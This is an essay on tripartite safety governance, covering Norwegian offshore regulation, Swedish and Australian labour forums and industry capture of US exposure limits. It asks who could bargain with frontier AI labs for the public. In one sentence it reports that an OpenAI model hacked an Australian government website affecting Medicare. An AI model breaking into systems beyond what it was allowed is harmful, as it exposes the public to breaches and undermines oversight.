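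The Regulatory Forum deals with the rules, including how companies apply them in practice (Havtil's *What is tripartite collaboration*). At a meeting on 4 March 2026, Havtil presented amendments and gave members two weeks to propose changes in writing. It planned to bring the results back in June (Havtil's *Referat fra møte i Regelverksforum 4. mars 2026*). This process lets members influence a draft early, but they can't block it.

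Employers and unions can sometimes block a proposal informally. In one case the regulator asked them to discuss a controversial new well design, and they unanimously rejected it. The regulator could have decided alone, but a company would find it much harder to challenge a decision that its own competitors supported.

According to the Norwegian Government's *Follow-up of the HSE regime*, researchers found that offshore and onshore rules had developed differently, largely because of cooperation between the state, employers and unions.

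### Goals in the law, details in a standard

Most Norwegian offshore rules describe a result and leave the method to the company. For example, a company drilling a well must have barriers that have been tested and are sufficiently independent that one failure doesn't release oil and gas. The regulator's guidance refers to NORSOK D-010, an industry standard with detailed instructions for designing and testing these barriers. A company that follows the recommended standard can normally assume it has met the requirement, but a company that uses another method has to show that its method also meets it.

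The industry can therefore adopt a better valve without waiting for a minister to sign a new regulation. But the arrangement gives a lot of power to the specialists who write the standards, most of whom work for the companies. A union may win an argument about a safety goal in the Regulatory Forum and then lose the benefit in a technical committee, unless it can send someone who understands pressure in wells.

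Regulators also need expertise to judge an unusual method. When a rule sets a goal rather than a checklist, the inspector has to decide whether a different valve would hold, and can't just check that a specified valve is there.

### Counting near-misses together

In the dispute of the late 1990s, both sides claimed to know how safe the platforms were, but neither had figures the other accepted. The usual measure was the number of injuries that kept people off work, which is a poor indicator of the risk of an explosion. In 1999 the regulator began an annual survey of risk, now called RNNP, to settle the question.

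Companies supply the survey with data on gas leaks, problems with wells, damaged structures and other warning signs. Specialists evaluate the methods and draft conclusions, and the Safety Forum comments on them. A separate group with members from the different sides advises on developing the survey. Havtil (2026) says the parties' ownership of the process matters for carrying out the survey and acting on the results. A union or company that helped choose the indicators can't easily dismiss unwelcome results.

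The survey also weights near-misses by how many people they could have killed. If a minor leak counted as 1 and a serious loss of well control as 50 (invented weights), a year with ten minor leaks would score 10. A year with five minor leaks and one serious loss of well control would score 55, despite having fewer incidents.

Havtil counted 32 offshore near-misses in 2025 that could have led to a major accident, although its press release gives 34. The level has been stable since 2013 and is lower than before. The weighted score has also improved over the long term. Nobody died in an accident offshore that year, but 23 people were seriously injured, or 0.53 for every million hours worked. One worker died at Mongstad, an onshore plant.

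The results for maintenance were worse. The backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed platforms nearly doubled in a year, and more than 40 per cent of workers thought poor maintenance had reduced safety. Since both sides accept the survey, the unions could use these results without first proving them.

The government has also asked the two sides to interpret the evidence together. In 2025 the energy minister appointed a working group with eight members from each side, two from Havtil and a doctor as chair. The group's report, Energidepartementet's *Sikkerhet og arbeidsmiljø i havindustriene på norsk sokkel* (2026), records that a majority considered safety stable and high. A minority set out its own assessment. The unions said they felt growing pressure in their relations with employers, and the two sides disagreed about how much the industry needed to change.

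### When trust went too far

Norway's Office of the Auditor General (2019), which reports to parliament, published a critical investigation of the regulator, then called the Petroleum Safety Authority. Unions had complained about a rising number of incidents and doubted that the penalties were strong enough. The auditors studied four cases, mostly from 2013 to 2017, and found that supervision in those cases had done little to change the companies' behavior.

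Goliat, a platform in the Barents Sea run by the Italian company Eni, was the worst of them. Between 2012 and 2017 the regulator repeatedly found the same serious faults, including poor control of equipment that could ignite gas. In January 2016 it let Eni start using the platform without verifying that the company had met the conditions for its consent. Eni claimed to have fixed serious breaches when it had not. The regulator ordered Eni to stop production in autumn 2017, after someone reported concerns about the electrical system.

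Equinor appeared in three of the four cases. The auditors found that five serious incidents between 2004 and 2016 had many of the same causes, although the regulator had ordered the company to address them. Equinor's own investigation of a 2016 incident on the drilling rig Songa Endurance concluded that money had taken precedence over safety.

During the period, the Norwegian regulator suspended operations only once, and it had never issued a fine. In Ayres and Braithwaite's sulphur game, firms benefit from cooperating because the agency punishes a firm that evaded the rules the year before. But the Norwegian regulator kept cooperating with companies that had stopped cooperating, and in several cases it took their word that they had fixed a problem.

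The labour minister objected that the auditors had chosen unusually demanding projects that were unrepresentative of the industry. The auditors replied that they had chosen places that particularly needed attention, and that the regulator had watched these more closely than usual. The minister is right that four selected cases can't show how often supervision fails, but they are good evidence that it could fail where it mattered most. In Havtil's *Report from the Auditor General*, the regulator's director conceded that the criticism of its enforcement could be correct in certain cases.

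The Office of the Auditor General recommended more checks on whether companies had obeyed orders, and tougher penalties where necessary, but did not ask for a different system. Havtil seems to have become stricter since then. It issued more orders in 2025 than it had for many years, and responded to dangerous chemical exposures with a stop order and a report to the police.

Some officials had foreseen the problem. Forseth and Rosness drew on 37 interviews, most of them from 2013, with 105 people from the government and the industry. One ministry official wondered whether the regulator's habit of talking a lot to the companies would hold up if there was an accident. Another was "impressed, but a little worried". A safety representative said staff tidied up before the regulator's visits. The interviews help explain how a company could look better in a meeting than it was on the platform, though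 they can't measure how common such practices are.

### What the safety record can show

Norway's record is encouraging, but it's hard to know how much of it is due to cooperation with unions. The annual survey follows one industry over time and doesn't compare it with a similar industry that had no unions or forums. Companies also bought better equipment and learned from accidents elsewhere during those years, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

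Norway's petroleum tax and state ownership complicate comparisons with other countries. Norway taxes petroleum profits at 78 per cent, and companies can deduct what they spend on safety, so a measure that costs 100 million kroner costs a profitable company only about 22 million after tax. The state also owns most of Equinor. If a country copied the Safety Forum but taxed oil lightly, its companies might be less willing to spend on ventilation and spare parts.

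Workers also have to report incidents before anyone can count them. Berit Søgnen Sandven, who represented the engineers' union NITO in the 2026 working group, wrote in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mange ansatte i olje- og havindustri syns det er krevende å si ifra* (2026) that nearly a third of offshore workers reported problems with speaking up about safety. She thought employees of contractors found it particularly difficult. If more people keep quiet, the number of reported minor injuries falls without anyone being safer. Large gas leaks are harder to hide, so counts of them are probably more reliable. The survey covered only about a quarter of hours worked, and the workers who didn't answer may have had different experiences.

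Scholz's study of American states had a related problem, because it measured workers' involvement by their complaints. A better study would compare similar workplaces in one country with and without safety representatives, and count outcomes that don't depend on anyone's willingness to report them. Deaths would qualify, but too few occur on Norwegian platforms for such a comparison.

Rare disasters are harder still. The auditors noted that the regulator's area had had no major accident since 1985. If the real chance of one were 2 per cent a year, the industry would still have a roughly even chance of going the next 33 years without one. A long quiet period is some evidence of safety, but near-misses are so useful because a moderately lucky industry can have the same accident record as a very safe one.

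### Swedish employers walk out

Sweden once gave employers and unions more formal power than Norway's forums do, with seats on the boards of public agencies, including the one responsible for workplace safety. In 1991 the Swedish Employers' Confederation decided to give up its seats. It argued that interest groups should not help run public agencies, and that sitting on the boards made employers share responsibility for decisions they didn't control. The centre-right government that took office later that year ended interest-group representation on most boards, so the unions lost their seats too.

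Much of the system continued without the boards. Employers and unions still nominated members of the Labour Court, which settles disputes about collective agreements. They also kept a joint organisation, now called Prevent, which has produced safety training and advice since the 1940s. Safety representatives could still stop dangerous work because their powers came from law. The agency kept consulting both sides about new rules.

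Collective bargaining also recovered its central role. Unions and employers in manufacturing signed a new agreement on how to negotiate in 1997, and Kjellberg sees clear parallels with the Saltsjöbaden agreement, including the threat of state regulation. A new basic agreement in 2022 covered job security and retraining, and the state supported it with public money and a change in the law. Kjellberg describes this as an expansion of cooperation with the state, whose boards the employers had left three decades earlier.

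The walkout is weak evidence of what happens to safety without joint boards, because Sweden entered a deep recession at the same time. The country lost many jobs in construction and manufacturing, which are among the more dangerous industries, so injuries would have fallen whoever sat on the boards.

The employers' withdrawal shows that a joint body is fragile if one side can close it by leaving. The employers lost little by giving up their seats because they could still lobby ministers and comment on drafts. A safety representative's power to stop a machine was much more durable because no employers' association could withdraw from it.

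### Conditions the cases share

In all these cases, both sides could make a deal and get their own members to respect it. The Danish and Swedish confederations could promise to limit strikes because they had some control over the unions that would call them. High membership helped, but it isn't necessary everywhere. In Norway, only 37 per cent of private-sector employees belong to a union, and the state fills some of the gaps by extending agreements and by giving safety representatives rights that cover everyone in the workplace.

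The parties also knew they would meet again. An oil company that misled the unions about a platform would face the same people in the Safety Forum a few months later. This gave each side a reason to protect its reputation, although the Goliat case shows that a good reputation can also lead a regulator to stop checking.

The state could act when the parties disagreed, and both sides believed it might. Inspectors decide when an employer says it can't carry out a committee's decision, and Havtil decides when an employer disputes a stop. Havtil's decision on the helicopters was arguably wrong, but it at least had to make one and defend it. The unions could also appeal to politicians and journalists when they thought the regulator was too soft, much as the third party in Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme could bypass the agency.

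Good evidence helped employers, unions and governments agree, but it took years to build. The risk survey has more than 25 years of data on hazards the industry understands fairly well. Newer technologies don't automatically get the same treatment. Bergh (2026), in *Arbeidstakermedvirkning i utvikling og bruk av nye teknologier som KI*, told the Safety Forum that Havtil had found little effort since 2022 to give offshore workers more say over new tools such as AI.

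Finally, most of the people in danger had representatives, so nobody had to work out who the victims were or find an organisation to speak for them. The workers who got tinnitus could complain to a colleague they had elected, who might have taken the same flight. Contractors' employees were less secure, but they could join a union and vote.

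## Who could bargain for the people at risk from AI

Workers who might die in an explosion on a Norwegian oil platform can elect a safety representative, join a union and strike. Most people at risk from a frontier model can do none of this, because they don't work for the lab. In September 2026 Australians learned that an OpenAI model had hacked a government website, according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026). The breach affected Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, though the model reached no sensitive personal data. The patients who depend on Medicare had no representative at OpenAI and could not strike in protest.

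Somebody else would have to bargain for the people at risk from AI. A good negotiator would know enough to recognise a weak safety test, could withhold something an AI lab wants, and would answer to the people who might be hurt. Each candidate lacks at least one of these qualifications.

| Possible counterparty | What it knows | What it can withhold | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unions in firms that use AI | How AI tools change jobs | Labour, and cooperation with new tools | Members in those firms |
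| Lab employees | How the lab builds and tests its models | Scarce skills | Nobody outside the lab |
| Civil society groups | The law, and complaints from the public | Endorsement | Boards, donors and sometimes members |
| Insurers | Past claims | Cover | Shareholders or policyholders |
| Large customers | How a model behaves in their own systems | Revenue | Owners and their own customers |
| Governments as buyers | Intelligence about threats, and their own use of AI | Contracts | Ministers, and indirectly voters |

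### What unions have won

Unions have the most practice at bargaining, and some of their agreements on AI are strict. According to Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*, the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract restricts AI-generated scripts and lets writers decide whether to use AI software. Film studios need an actor's consent to create a digital replica. The delivery company UPS agreed that before 2028 it would not introduce drones, driverless vehicles or other technology that would eliminate large parts of its workforce. In Las Vegas, hotel housekeepers analysed records from the software that directed their work and won back control over the order in which they clean rooms.

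The writers struck for nearly five months to get their contract, which few other groups of workers could do. Only about 10 per cent of American workers have a union. Randi Weingarten, who leads a teachers' union, complained in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) that without a law, unions have to proceed "contract by contract, court by court". Employers want clauses that preserve their right to choose technology. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) reports that two public-sector unions in Ontario brought AI clauses to contract talks this autumn, and that an arbitration ruling showed how strongly employers there resist such clauses.

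German law gives workers a stronger position. Deutsche Telekom's management must consult the works council, which employees elect, before buying a new technology. If the tool poses a risk to workers, the two sides decide together whether to prohibit it or negotiate over its use. A joint committee also checks AI systems against ethics rules that both sides have accepted.

However, these agreements only govern how an employer uses AI. A works council can keep out software that judges the tone of a call-centre worker's voice, but it has no say in whether the lab that trained the underlying model checked that the model couldn't help someone design a pathogen.

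### Australia's forum without a veto

Australia has a tripartite body for AI at work, the AI Employment and Workplaces Forum. Amanda Rishworth, the employment minister, convened its first ministerial meeting on 29 April 2026. The Australian Government classifies the forum as a "non-statutory advisory structure" (*AI Employment and Workplaces Forum*), so it has no legal power to make rules. The government lists eleven members besides the minister, none of whom represents a frontier lab. They include leaders of the main employers' associations and of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU).

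The day before the meeting, Rishworth told a business audience that tripartism "does not, and should not, involve a right of veto". This reassured employers who feared that consultation could lead to a ban, according to HRD's *Government moves to rein in workplace AI*. The unions had wanted six months' notice of job cuts caused by AI, but got a forum that meets at least three times a year and a chance to influence a government review of whether workplace law is adequate for AI. Briefing papers released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that officials planned to ask members for gaps in the law and cases that illustrated them. The government would decide whether to publish the result.

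By the ILO's definition this is consultation, and so far it has had little visible effect on individual workplaces. Sugue (2026), in *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry*, reports that the ACTU's secretary, Melissa Donnelly, told a parliamentary committee in November that workers still had little meaningful say. National Australia Bank had just announced 2,500 job cuts. Donnelly said the bank's managers would not tell the union whether AI was a cause, although its chief executive then denied in the media that it was. A union can hardly bargain over AI's part in job cuts if the employer won't tell it whether AI was involved.

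Other governments have done less. In The Irish Times' *Workers as well as employers need to feel AI benefit* (2026), an Irish union leader complained that the health service had taken advice on its AI strategy from 30 organisations, none of which represented workers. Canada now has a federal council on labour and AI, where the public employees' union CUPE asked in September for transparency, consultation and legal protection.

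Australia's rules on dangerous models came from outside the forum. The government ordered a review after the Medicare breach, and on 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a safety regulator with power to impose "significant penalties". AI companies will have to report security incidents and let in independent evaluators. Albanese also accepted the review's proposal for a new offence for companies that build a model without taking reasonable steps to stop it from doing harm.

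The ACTU had lobbied for something like this for two years. In *Unions seizing the opportunities of AI and protecting the fair go* (2025), it asked for a national AI authority and consultation at work. It later demanded that the government make regulation "a precondition of AI frontier training in Australia", according to its *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*. That precondition would give Australia some leverage over a lab that wants Australian land and electricity, but only the government can use it. The hack probably did more than the unions to bring about the announcement, which came within two months of the news.

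### Danish and Swedish unions prefer to negotiate

Unions and employers in Denmark and Sweden are sceptical of legislating on AI and would rather settle the matter between themselves or with the government, according to FAOS's *Social Partner Responses to AI in Denmark and Sweden* (2024), which summarises a study by Anna Ilsøe, Trine P. Larsen and colleagues. Denmark has relied more on collective agreements, and Sweden more on tripartite commissions. The EU's AI Act drew criticism in both countries because it is legislation.

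This attitude is reasonable for rosters or retraining, since the two sides know the workplace better than a parliament does. It's less helpful to people outside the workplace. If a Danish bank and its union both prefer an agreement to a law, the agreement may serve the bank's staff well, but it does nothing for a stranger defrauded with the help of the same AI model the bank uses.

There is little evidence about what bargaining over AI achieves, even for staff. Hedin, Fredriksson and Brunell (2026), in *The impact of AI on working life*, reviewed 1,280 research abstracts and interviewed twelve experts for the Nordic Council of Ministers. Nordic research made up just under a tenth of the material. They concluded that researchers still need to find out whether Nordic bargaining institutions address AI at all, and what workers gain when they do. The Nordic record on helicopters and gas leaks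 is therefore weak evidence about AI, even inside the workplace.

### What lab employees can withhold

Lab employees know far more about the danger than any other private party. In July 2026, staff at several companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the automation of AI research. It warns that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control AI systems, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

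*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) counted signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on the day of release. The total later reached 1,171. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies may need to coordinate. This is useful because an engineer who privately favours a slowdown may keep quiet if everyone else seems content, and can now see that they aren't.

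But the petition fell well short of bargaining. The signatories addressed the government rather than their employers, and did not threaten to stop work. They also included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both of whom would be on the employer's side in any ordinary negotiation.

Lab staff have shown that they can force a company to change course. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned, and Altman was back within a week. No safety representative has ever had that much power, but the employees used it to restore a chief executive, when many of them expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many would presumably have wanted Altman back even without the share sale. Still, employees who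 hold shares in a lab bear part of the cost of any delay they negotiate, which makes them awkward representatives of everyone else.

A formal union would not solve this by itself. American law requires a unionised employer to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over which products to make. A lab could refuse to discuss a release date, and a union that went on strike to force the discussion would be on weak legal ground. Technology workers' unions have so far focused on jobs. In Britain, the Communication Workers Union launched an inquiry this autumn with help from members who build and evaluate AI, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU Tech / UTAW* (2026). The inquiry is mainly about how AI makes their own work worse.

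Employees could help outsiders bargain by sharing test results with them, but this too depends heavily on the employer. Suppose a lab dismisses a safety researcher for describing a model's test results to an outside evaluator. The lab says the researcher broke its confidentiality rules, and the researcher says the evaluator needed the results to do its work.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A lab does need to protect some secrets, and a well-meaning researcher could mishandle them. If the researcher had been a safety representative in the Norwegian sense, a statute would have specified what they could disclose and to whom, and an authority outside the company could have decided whether they had gone too far. At present the lab writes the confidentiality rules, investigates breaches and chooses the penalty, so a cautious employee has good reason to say less than the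 rules allow.

### When consumer groups walked out

Civil society groups are free of that pressure, but in 2015 they found that companies in another industry would concede little to keep them in negotiations. The US Commerce Department had begun talks in February 2014 on a voluntary privacy code for facial recognition. The participants included technology companies, trade associations, and consumer and civil liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

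The talks broke down over consent. The groups wanted companies to get a person's permission before using facial recognition to identify them. When the industry resisted, the groups raised the extreme case of a company identifying a stranger on a public street by name. The industry representatives would not accept a consent rule even for this. In June 2015, after 16 months, nine groups left together.

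Their departure brought the companies some bad publicity and weakened their claim to broad support, but it didn't stop the talks. The remaining participants finished a set of recommended practices in 2016. The practices did not require consent in the case of the stranger on the street, and any company could ignore them. Congress was not about to pass a law, so companies could carry on as before without an agreement, and the groups could withhold nothing valuable enough to win a concession on consent.

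In Illinois, by contrast, a 2008 law requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face, and lets individuals sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Facebook users there sued over a feature that suggested names for the people in photographs, and the company paid $650 million to settle. The users did not have to take part in the Washington negotiations to get this result. The groups that walked out of those negotiations had expertise and the public's sympathy, but they achieved less on consent than a statute that any resident could enforce.

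AI labs might value endorsement from public-interest groups somewhat more than the facial-recognition companies did, because the labs want foreign governments to accept their standards. A body that lost all its public-interest members would find it harder to persuade Brazil or India that it was impartial. This gives the groups some leverage at the start, when the labs still need their names on the announcement, and much less once the body is running.

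### Insurers, customers and public buyers

Commercial parties can withhold something a lab values. An insurer can impose a safety standard without a committee by refusing to cover a risky lab or charging it more. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer does this with INPO's grades. But an insurer only has an incentive to prevent losses it would have to pay for.

A cap on cover removes most of an insurer's incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer covers the first $1 billion of a lab's liability, and the worst accident would cost the public $100 billion. Extra tests would cost $50 million and cut the chance of that accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The public would gain 0.5 per cent of $100 billion, or $500 million, so the tests are well worth doing. The insurer would save only 0.5 per cent of $1 billion, or $5 million, so it has no reason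 to insist on them. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe.

A large customer has better information about ordinary failures. A bank that runs thousands of AI agents will notice when they leak data or ignore instructions, and can move its business to another lab. That pressure may improve reliability faster than a regulator would. But the bank has much less reason to care what the same model does for other customers. It might even resist a safeguard that protects strangers if it interrupts the bank's own work.

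Governments can ask for more when they buy AI, because they are supposed to care about everyone. But the terms can change with the government. Equitable Growth notes that in March 2024 the Biden administration encouraged federal agencies to consult their employees' unions about designing and using AI, and that the Trump administration later withdrew this guidance. A defence ministry may also want a model with fewer restrictions than the public would choose.

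A country that hosts data centres is in a similar position to a buyer. Rishworth said Australia would favour developers who invest in training construction workers, and suggested targets for apprentices on their sites. A government can ask for safety tests in the same way, which is in effect what the ACTU proposed. A small country has to be careful how much it asks for, because the lab could build elsewhere.

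### Money, lots and lawsuits

Public money could make weak negotiators better informed. Unions in Ireland, Italy and Pennsylvania won AI protections for about 30,000 members, but relied on technical help from other unions, federations or academics, according to Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers*. Since 2021, German law has made employers pay for an expert whom the works council, rather than the employer, engages.

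California has long done something comparable for electricity prices. Its utilities commission can order a utility to pay the costs of a consumer group that made a substantial contribution to a decision. A levy on frontier labs could fund the same arrangement for AI. At Thomas's figure of $1 million a year for a good engineer, a staff of five would cost $5 million a year, a large expense for a charity but a trivial one for the labs combined. However, groups in California are paid only afterwards, so a small one needs savings or a loan to get through the case. Money also would not have saved the facial-recognition talks, where the groups understood the technology well enough but had nothing to bargain with.

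Another remedy is to fill some seats by lot, as courts do with juries. Ireland chose 99 citizens at random for an assembly that considered its abortion law, and voters later approved a change along the lines the assembly recommended. Companies can't cultivate members chosen this way years in advance, and those members have no donors to please. The panel has to be fairly large to include small groups reliably. A group making up 5 per cent of the population would be missing from a random panel of 12 about 54 per cent of the time (0.95¹²), but less than 1 per cent of the time from a panel of 99.

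People chosen by lot have no mandate and can't promise that anyone will accept a deal they negotiate, but they might do better as judges. If a lab and a public-interest group failed to agree, each could submit a final proposal, and a panel of them would have to choose one without changing it. American baseball settles some players' salaries this way. An extreme proposal will probably lose, so both sides have a reason to be moderate. The panel would still depend on whoever selects its expert witnesses, and a national panel would leave out foreigners whom the lab's model could also harm.

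A group with the right to sue can bargain by offering not to. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted their third party to have the right for this reason, and the Illinois law shows that it can put pressure on even a very rich company. In 2019, the state's supreme court held that people could sue over a violation without proving any further harm. But the right depends on the legislature's continued support. In 2024, Illinois limited each person to a single recovery for repeated scans by the same company.

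Suing over a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone is harder in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that a risk of future harm alone does not entitle people to damages in federal court, even if Congress has said they may sue. Someone who lives near a water plant would probably lose a suit claiming that an AI lab's careless testing had made an attack on the plant more likely. Federal courts have been more receptive to people who were denied information that a statute entitled them to. A law that requires labs to publish specified test results may therefore give the public a firmer right to sue than a law that only requires good tests.

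## Whether industry ends up writing the rules

Even when someone speaks for the public, an industry can steer a committee by filling its seats, paying for the research it reads, supplying the only data or hiring the experts it trusts. Counting the committee's members, which is how most people check for bias, detects only the first of these. A list of limits for chemicals in workplace air shows how much influence companies can have without a majority, or even a vote.

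### How a private list became law

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a private association, despite its name. Its first members were government officials who monitored workplace hazards, and academics and industry consultants joined within a few years. Since the 1940s its committee has published threshold limit values, the concentrations at which it believes nearly all workers can breathe a substance every day without harm. *The History and Biological Basis of Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemical Agents* (Paustenbach, Cowan and Sahmel, 2011) reports that the committee meant the values for hygienists to apply with their own judgment, not for legal enforcement.

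The US government nevertheless applied the 1968 list to its contractors. When Congress created OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, it gave the agency two years to adopt existing standards without hearings or public comment. In 1971 OSHA issued about 425 exposure limits, mostly taken from the contractor rules. Many other countries also borrowed from the list.

### When only the companies have the data

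The committee had to ask companies for help because hardly anyone else had measured what the chemicals did to workers. State agencies had few staff and no proper laboratories, and university researchers depended on industry for grants and their students' jobs. Companies were reluctant to share what they knew, partly because injured workers who sued could subpoena it. In 1969 the committee's chairman, Herbert Stokinger, called the chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances "pathetic".

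Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, reviewed the committee's published reasons for each limit. They found 15 substances whose limits rested entirely on unpublished company information, and another 89 for which they judged such information important. Together these made up more than a sixth of the list. Castleman and Ziem conceded that other experts would classify some substances differently.

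Very little of this evidence was still available to check. New Jersey's health department asked 17 companies for what they had sent the committee. It asked Dow Chemical about 33 chemicals and received nothing. The committee had cited many years of experience without ill effects for zinc stearate, a powder used in making rubber. That statement came from a letter by B.F. Goodrich, which had thrown the letter away and said nobody had done an organised study of the workers.

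Some of the documents that did turn up were more worrying than the committee's summaries. The committee reported that a DuPont experiment on six rats had caused no deaths, but didn't mention that all six had shrunken testicles. Castleman and Ziem could not establish whether DuPont had told the committee about this.

Company employees also drafted limits for their own employers' products. They sat with the committee as consultants, officially without a vote. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, used minutes and other records to show that the committee had assigned more than 40 Dow products to Theodore Torkelson, a Dow toxicologist. DuPont employees handled about 20 DuPont products. ACGIH replied that the whole committee approved every limit and shared responsibility for it. But a typical meeting covered 20 to 30 substances, and the members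 were volunteers, so they had little time to check one another's work.

The committee handled vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, particularly badly. In 1961, when the committee's limit was 500 parts per million, Torkelson published animal tests showing harm at 100 and recommended a limit of 50. The committee proposed 50 a few years later. Stokinger then met 50 company representatives, who told him the proposed limit might be too low, and Torkelson himself suggested waiting for more experience. The committee waited until 1971 and then set the limit at 200.

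In 1974, the public learned that vinyl chloride workers had died of a rare liver cancer. OSHA cut the legal exposure limit from 500 parts per million to 1, and the American industry met it and went back to growing. In the 1960s, companies had resisted a limit of 50 parts per million.

Companies sometimes set stricter limits for themselves than they recommended to the committee. Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts official who retired from the committee in 1975, complained that industry representatives often proposed limits well above those in force at their own plants. A loose official limit reduced the cost of regulation and helped manufacturers in court, where they could say that nobody had expected harm below that limit.

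### Paying for research and hiring experts

Companies that pay for research can mislead a committee without faking any results, by withholding the unfavorable ones. The Saranac Laboratory in New York State studied asbestos confidentially for its manufacturers. According to Castleman and Ziem, the manufacturers wanted to publish some of the results, but not the animal experiments in which asbestos caused lung cancer. Arthur Vorwald, the laboratory's director, left those experiments out of a 1951 publication and joined the ACGIH committee the same year.

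An expert can have clients in the industry and sit on several committees at once. Paul Gross, who had done confidential work for the asbestos company Manville, joined the ACGIH committee in 1964 and chaired its subcommittee on dusts. In 1969, while serving on a government committee, he secretly gave drafts of its report to three asbestos companies.

The people who argue about this history have also testified for interested parties, Paustenbach for companies in lawsuits over chemical exposure and Castleman for people suing asbestos manufacturers. This is a reason to check their evidence, which they have published, rather than to ignore them.

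### Limits that followed the factories

Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, tested the limits against the committee's own references. They collected the published studies that reported both a group's exposure and how many of its members suffered ill effects. For the 1986 limits, they used only groups exposed at or below the limit.

| | 1976 limits | 1986 limits |
|---|---|---|
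| Groups with usable data | 158 | 72 |
| People affected at or below the limit | 17% | 14% |
| Variation in ill effects explained by exposure relative to the limit | 0.5% | 17% |
| Variation in limits explained by exposures in the cited studies | 26% | 61% |

If the limits were real thresholds, few people exposed below them should have been affected, and many more above them. In the 1976 data, how far a group's exposure was above or below the limit barely predicted how many people were affected. The limits matched the exposures measured in the studies much more closely. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the limits reflected what the committee thought industry could already achieve.

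Part of this pattern has a more innocent explanation. A committee that relies on a study will tend to choose a limit near the exposures in that study, even if it cares only about health. Many of the groups were also tiny, with a median of about ten people. But this can't explain why the committee cited studies that contradicted its limits. It set the limit for acetaldehyde at 100 parts per million to prevent excessive eye irritation, but in one of the studies it cited, most of the 12 volunteers had irritated eyes at 50.

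The committee's chairmen defended the limits as health-based. Stokinger wrote in 1988 that no serious health effects had occurred at or below them in more than 40 years. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's reductions, which lowered the benzene limit from 100 parts per million to 10. In 1968 he had written that "realistic" limits avoided "wasteful over-engineering of plant processes", which seems to be more of an engineering concern than a medical one.

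Paustenbach and colleagues offer a better defence. They argue that the early committees produced generally protective limits when toxicology was still young, and that having any limit gave companies a target. They report that large American companies usually lowered concentrations in anticipation of stricter limits. The committee also warned every year that a small percentage of workers might suffer at or below the limit. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Surveillance of the working environment* notes the complaints about secret industry data but adds that professionals still widely respect the limits as guidelines. A rough limit was probably much better than none in 1946, but it was a weaker basis for a law 25 years later.

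### The update that a court threw out

OSHA's 1971 limits soon fell behind because the ACGIH committee kept revising its list, while OSHA had to justify each change at length. In 1989 OSHA tried to catch up with a single rule covering 428 substances. It again started from the ACGIH list, which it considered the only one ready to use.

Robinson, Paxman and Rappaport (1991), in *Implications of OSHA's Reliance on TLVs in Developing the Air Contaminants Standard*, disagreed. The government had its own research institute, NIOSH, whose legal job was to advise OSHA. OSHA left it out of the project at first and then gave it six weeks to comment on the proposed limits. NIOSH judged 98 of the limits too weak. It had its own numerical recommendations for 50 of these substances, and OSHA's limits were higher in every case, typically by a factor of 2.5. OSHA also excluded 42 substances on which NIOSH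 had recommended action, because ACGIH had not evaluated them. (Robinson and colleagues overstate one point. They describe 104 ACGIH limits as resting on nothing but unpublished allegations, when Castleman and Ziem had found only 15.)

Industry groups challenged the rule because they thought OSHA had not justified it. The AFL-CIO union federation also challenged it, because it thought the limits protected workers too little. In July 1992 a federal appeals court threw out the entire rule. In its opinion (Justia, *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations*), the court accepted that OSHA could regulate many substances at once but required evidence and an explanation for each limit. For most substances, OSHA had cited a few studies and then announced a limit. It had also set a limit for vinyl bromide at which it expected 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers over their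 working lives, and said it lacked the time and resources to analyse the substance further.

The AFL-CIO's Margaret Seminario told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning was "not incorrect" but the outcome was "extreme and unfortunate". She wanted the unchallenged limits to stay in force. From March 1993 OSHA enforced only the older limits, according to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*. OSHA had estimated that the new rule would prevent 683 deaths a year. Even limits shaped by industry would often have been stricter than the older ones. A government that borrows a private list therefore needs a way to correct bad entries without losing the rest.

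### A packed meeting and a helpful letter

Companies also use standards against one another. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 a manufacturer of plastic conduit, the pipe that protects wiring inside buildings, asked the association to allow its product. An expert panel agreed, and the proposal then needed only a vote of approval at the annual meeting.

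Producers of steel conduit recruited 230 people, including sales agents, office staff and a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote against the proposal. Organisers directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The producers raised a legitimate concern that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, but none of their recruits spoke at the meeting to explain it.

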